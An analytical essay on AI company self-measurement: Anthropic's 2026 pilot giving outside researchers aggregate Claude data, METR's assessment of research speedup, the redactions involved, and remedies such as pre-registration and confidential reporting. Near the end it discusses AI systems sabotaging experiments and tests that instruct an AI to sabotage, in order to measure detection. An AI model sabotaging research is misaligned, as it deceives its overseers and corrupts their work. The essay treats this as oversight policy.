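The strongest argument for companies measuring their own products is that outsiders lack most of the data. Anthropic acknowledges that a few laboratories hold most of the information on how people use AI. Outsiders can read the laboratories' analyses, which are often designed around the laboratories' questions, or study public collections of chats, which overrepresent casual use. If companies stopped publishing because of the conflict of interest, the public would know less.

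### Outside researchers with Claude's data

In 2026, Anthropic tried to separate control of the data from the choice of questions by letting a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR design their own studies of Claude conversations. It believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. The groups saw only totals and cluster descriptions, not raw transcripts.

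The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The research groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Each group had about 60 days to analyze its data before sharing a draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool, and says the conclusions are the researchers' own.

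Before handing over the data, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and redacted or removed a few:

| Group | Share of clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out the question that Anthropic removed entirely. Anthropic gave the groups a brief reason for each removal. On misuse, Anthropic shared most of the tool's findings but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

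Removing 3% or 4% of conversations would hardly change an estimate of how many people use Claude for legal questions, but it could matter much more for estimates of rare behavior. The Stanford removals covered more than fifty times the share of conversations (0.076%) in which Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs. A researcher studying attempts to defeat safeguards would have lost the conversations she needed.

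The pilot did much to solve two problems by letting outsiders choose the questions and by barring Anthropic from suppressing conclusions just because they were unwelcome. Anthropic also published the exact data the groups received, so other researchers can check the groups' analyses. The Stanford group reported friction in half of all conversations, an unflattering finding for Anthropic.

Several conflicts remain:

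- **Who takes part.** Anthropic picked groups it already had relationships with, partly because it trusted them to cope with a rough pilot. A known critic might have asked different questions.
- **Which conversations count.** The data came only from individuals on free and paid plans. Anthropic left out its Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the pilot can't test claims about business use. For Claude Code, it also left out anyone who had not agreed to let the company train on their data.
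- **Who pays.** Anthropic funded all the runs on Claude data and, where necessary, gave the groups credits for their tests on public chats.
- **Who decides what to release.** The final decision on what data to share rested with Anthropic's Societal Impacts team.
- **Who judges.** Claude answered every question, so the groups inherited its blind spots and could not look at a conversation to see whether it was right.

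Anthropic also put METR in touch with its economics team because both were studying coding sessions. Anthropic thinks this contact improved both projects, and it may well have. But if the two teams' findings later agree, that agreement will be weaker evidence than if the teams had worked independently.

Outside privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the released data and failed. Their audit did not test whether Claude's answers were correct. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and in response Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster. This will protect users better but hide more of the rare behavior from future researchers.

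### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic was much more thorough than the pilot. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

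Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests. METR studied scores from unreleased models without asking to use the models themselves. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled what evidence METR could publish.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. The alternative analyses gave the range of 1.1 to 2.9 mentioned earlier, and METR thought most of them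 fit the data about equally well.

A company could have defended several of those figures. It might have preferred 2.9 if it was about to sell shares, or 1.1 if it wanted to stay below a safety threshold. It could also have cited informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, in which employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Having an outsider choose and explain the main figure was valuable even though Anthropic supplied the data.

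The redactions reduce that value. METR saw material that it could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but only METR's interpretation is public.

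Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If AI is already accelerating research, keeping such details from competitors could serve safety as well as profit. Readers can't tell how much each motive influenced a particular redaction.

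The contract terms alone give little indication of how much a company will remove. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the company's safety case for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review but redacted nothing. However, that review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it contained less that a competitor could use. A company will want to remove more when the evaluator has learned more about how its laboratory works.

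Anthropic also dropped one part of the November assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. In September, Anthropic had proposed that the public be able to track how laboratories allocate computing power. Anthropic may have had a good practical reason for dropping the check, but an evaluator that the company invites can't insist on finishing.

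METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest. It accepts no payment for its evaluations but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also recognizes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access, which it depends on companies to grant. It doesn't need Anthropic's money, since its *Updates* page lists about $71 million in commitments from donors over six months in 2026.

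### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two.

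Anthropic described the speedup implied by one leading indicator as "less than two". METR calculated from figures in the private report that the implied speedup was 1.97. Anthropic's description was accurate, but METR suggested that "about two" would have been more informative. The problem was Anthropic's wording of a number it already had, not a mistake by a judge.

The wording mattered because of the early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

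In May, METR had already concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its low estimate of the risk, partly because the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In both reports, the weakness favored the conclusion that a company near a safety threshold would prefer. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and honest uncertainty could have produced either one. The public knows about the August wording only because Anthropic showed METR the private version and allowed it to publish the criticism.

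### Which remedy solves which problem

Proposals for making self-measurement more trustworthy address different faults, and a company could adopt one while leaving the most serious problem alone.

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A rival company's model as judge | Blind spots and preferences that the judge shares with the product | The owner's choice of questions, sample and date |
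| Pre-registered questions | Choosing the best-looking result afterwards | A flattering question chosen in advance |
| Published totals and prompts | Misleading summaries | Wrong labels on conversations that nobody can read |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's exclusive view of its data | Redactions, and the evaluator's need for access |
| Legal reporting duties | Silence about unwelcome results | Loose definitions and weak detection |

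The easiest remedy to try for this conflict of interest is to use a rival's model for the analysis, but sending private conversations to a competitor would create a privacy problem. A company could avoid this by running another developer's open-weight model on its own servers.

Pre-registration means publishing the questions, sample and analysis before seeing the results. In the example of the five estimates, it would bring the average published figure back from 42% to 30%. Anthropic's staff often need weeks of revision to find wording that works, so they would have to revise on one sample, settle on the wording, and then run the final version once on a fresh sample. The outside groups in the pilot did something close to this, because they settled their questions on public chats before Claude read any of the real ones. A company should also commit to a publication date, because otherwise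 it can register a study and never release it.

When a company publishes its totals and prompts, other people can check its results. For example, the Stanford group's write-up shows which conversations Anthropic's "over half" figure left out, and Thoughtful Technologist could test OpenAI's classifier because OpenAI had published the prompt. This remedy takes little effort and requires no trust in an evaluator.

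Embedded evaluators can see information missing from published data. Anthropic has expanded this approach since the assessment began. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions.

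Working with several companies helps an evaluator resist pressure from any one of them. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. If one company refuses access while its competitors grant it, the refusal is informative. Contracts could also help, for example by preventing a company from canceling an evaluation once it has started.

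None of these arrangements obliges a company to take part. Anthropic notes that companies pledged to work with outside evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a legal duty would also cover companies that would rather not, and would require them to keep reporting when the numbers turn against them. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for four in particular. The four leave companies very different amounts of room to influence the result:

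- The share of research spending that goes to computers and other capital comes from company accounts, which auditors can check.
- The division of computing power among research activities comes from usage records, but somebody has to decide which activity each job belongs to. This is close to what METR was unable to check at Anthropic.
- The use of AI in high-stakes research decisions comes from staff surveys, so it depends on how the company words the questions and which decisions it calls high-stakes.
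- The number of times AI systems tried to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, depends on the company noticing.

The last metric could easily reward companies for missing sabotage. Suppose AI systems attempt sabotage 20 times at each of two companies, and one company detects 18 attempts while the other detects four. If regulators or newspapers treat the lower count as better, both companies have a reason to look less carefully. Regulators would therefore need to test detection as well. Chan and colleagues include such a test among their other metrics. It involves instructing an AI system to sabotage work in a safe copy of the company's environment and recording how often the company catches it.

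Confidential reporting to a government answers the objection that disclosure helps competitors, because the government could read what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment without competitors seeing it. Chan and colleagues also suggest publishing totals for the whole industry. If four companies had 2, 3, 1 and 54 incidents, the public would see only the total, 60, and would not know that one company had nearly all of them. The government would know and could act, but the public would again have to trust someone else's reading of evidence it can't see.

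Using several metrics together makes it harder to give a misleading impression. A company might play down automation by emphasizing that people still approve every important decision, but a shrinking research staff and a growing share of computing power spent running its own models would suggest more automation than the company implies. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could start estimating headcount and computing use from public sources now, which would give regulators a check on what companies report.
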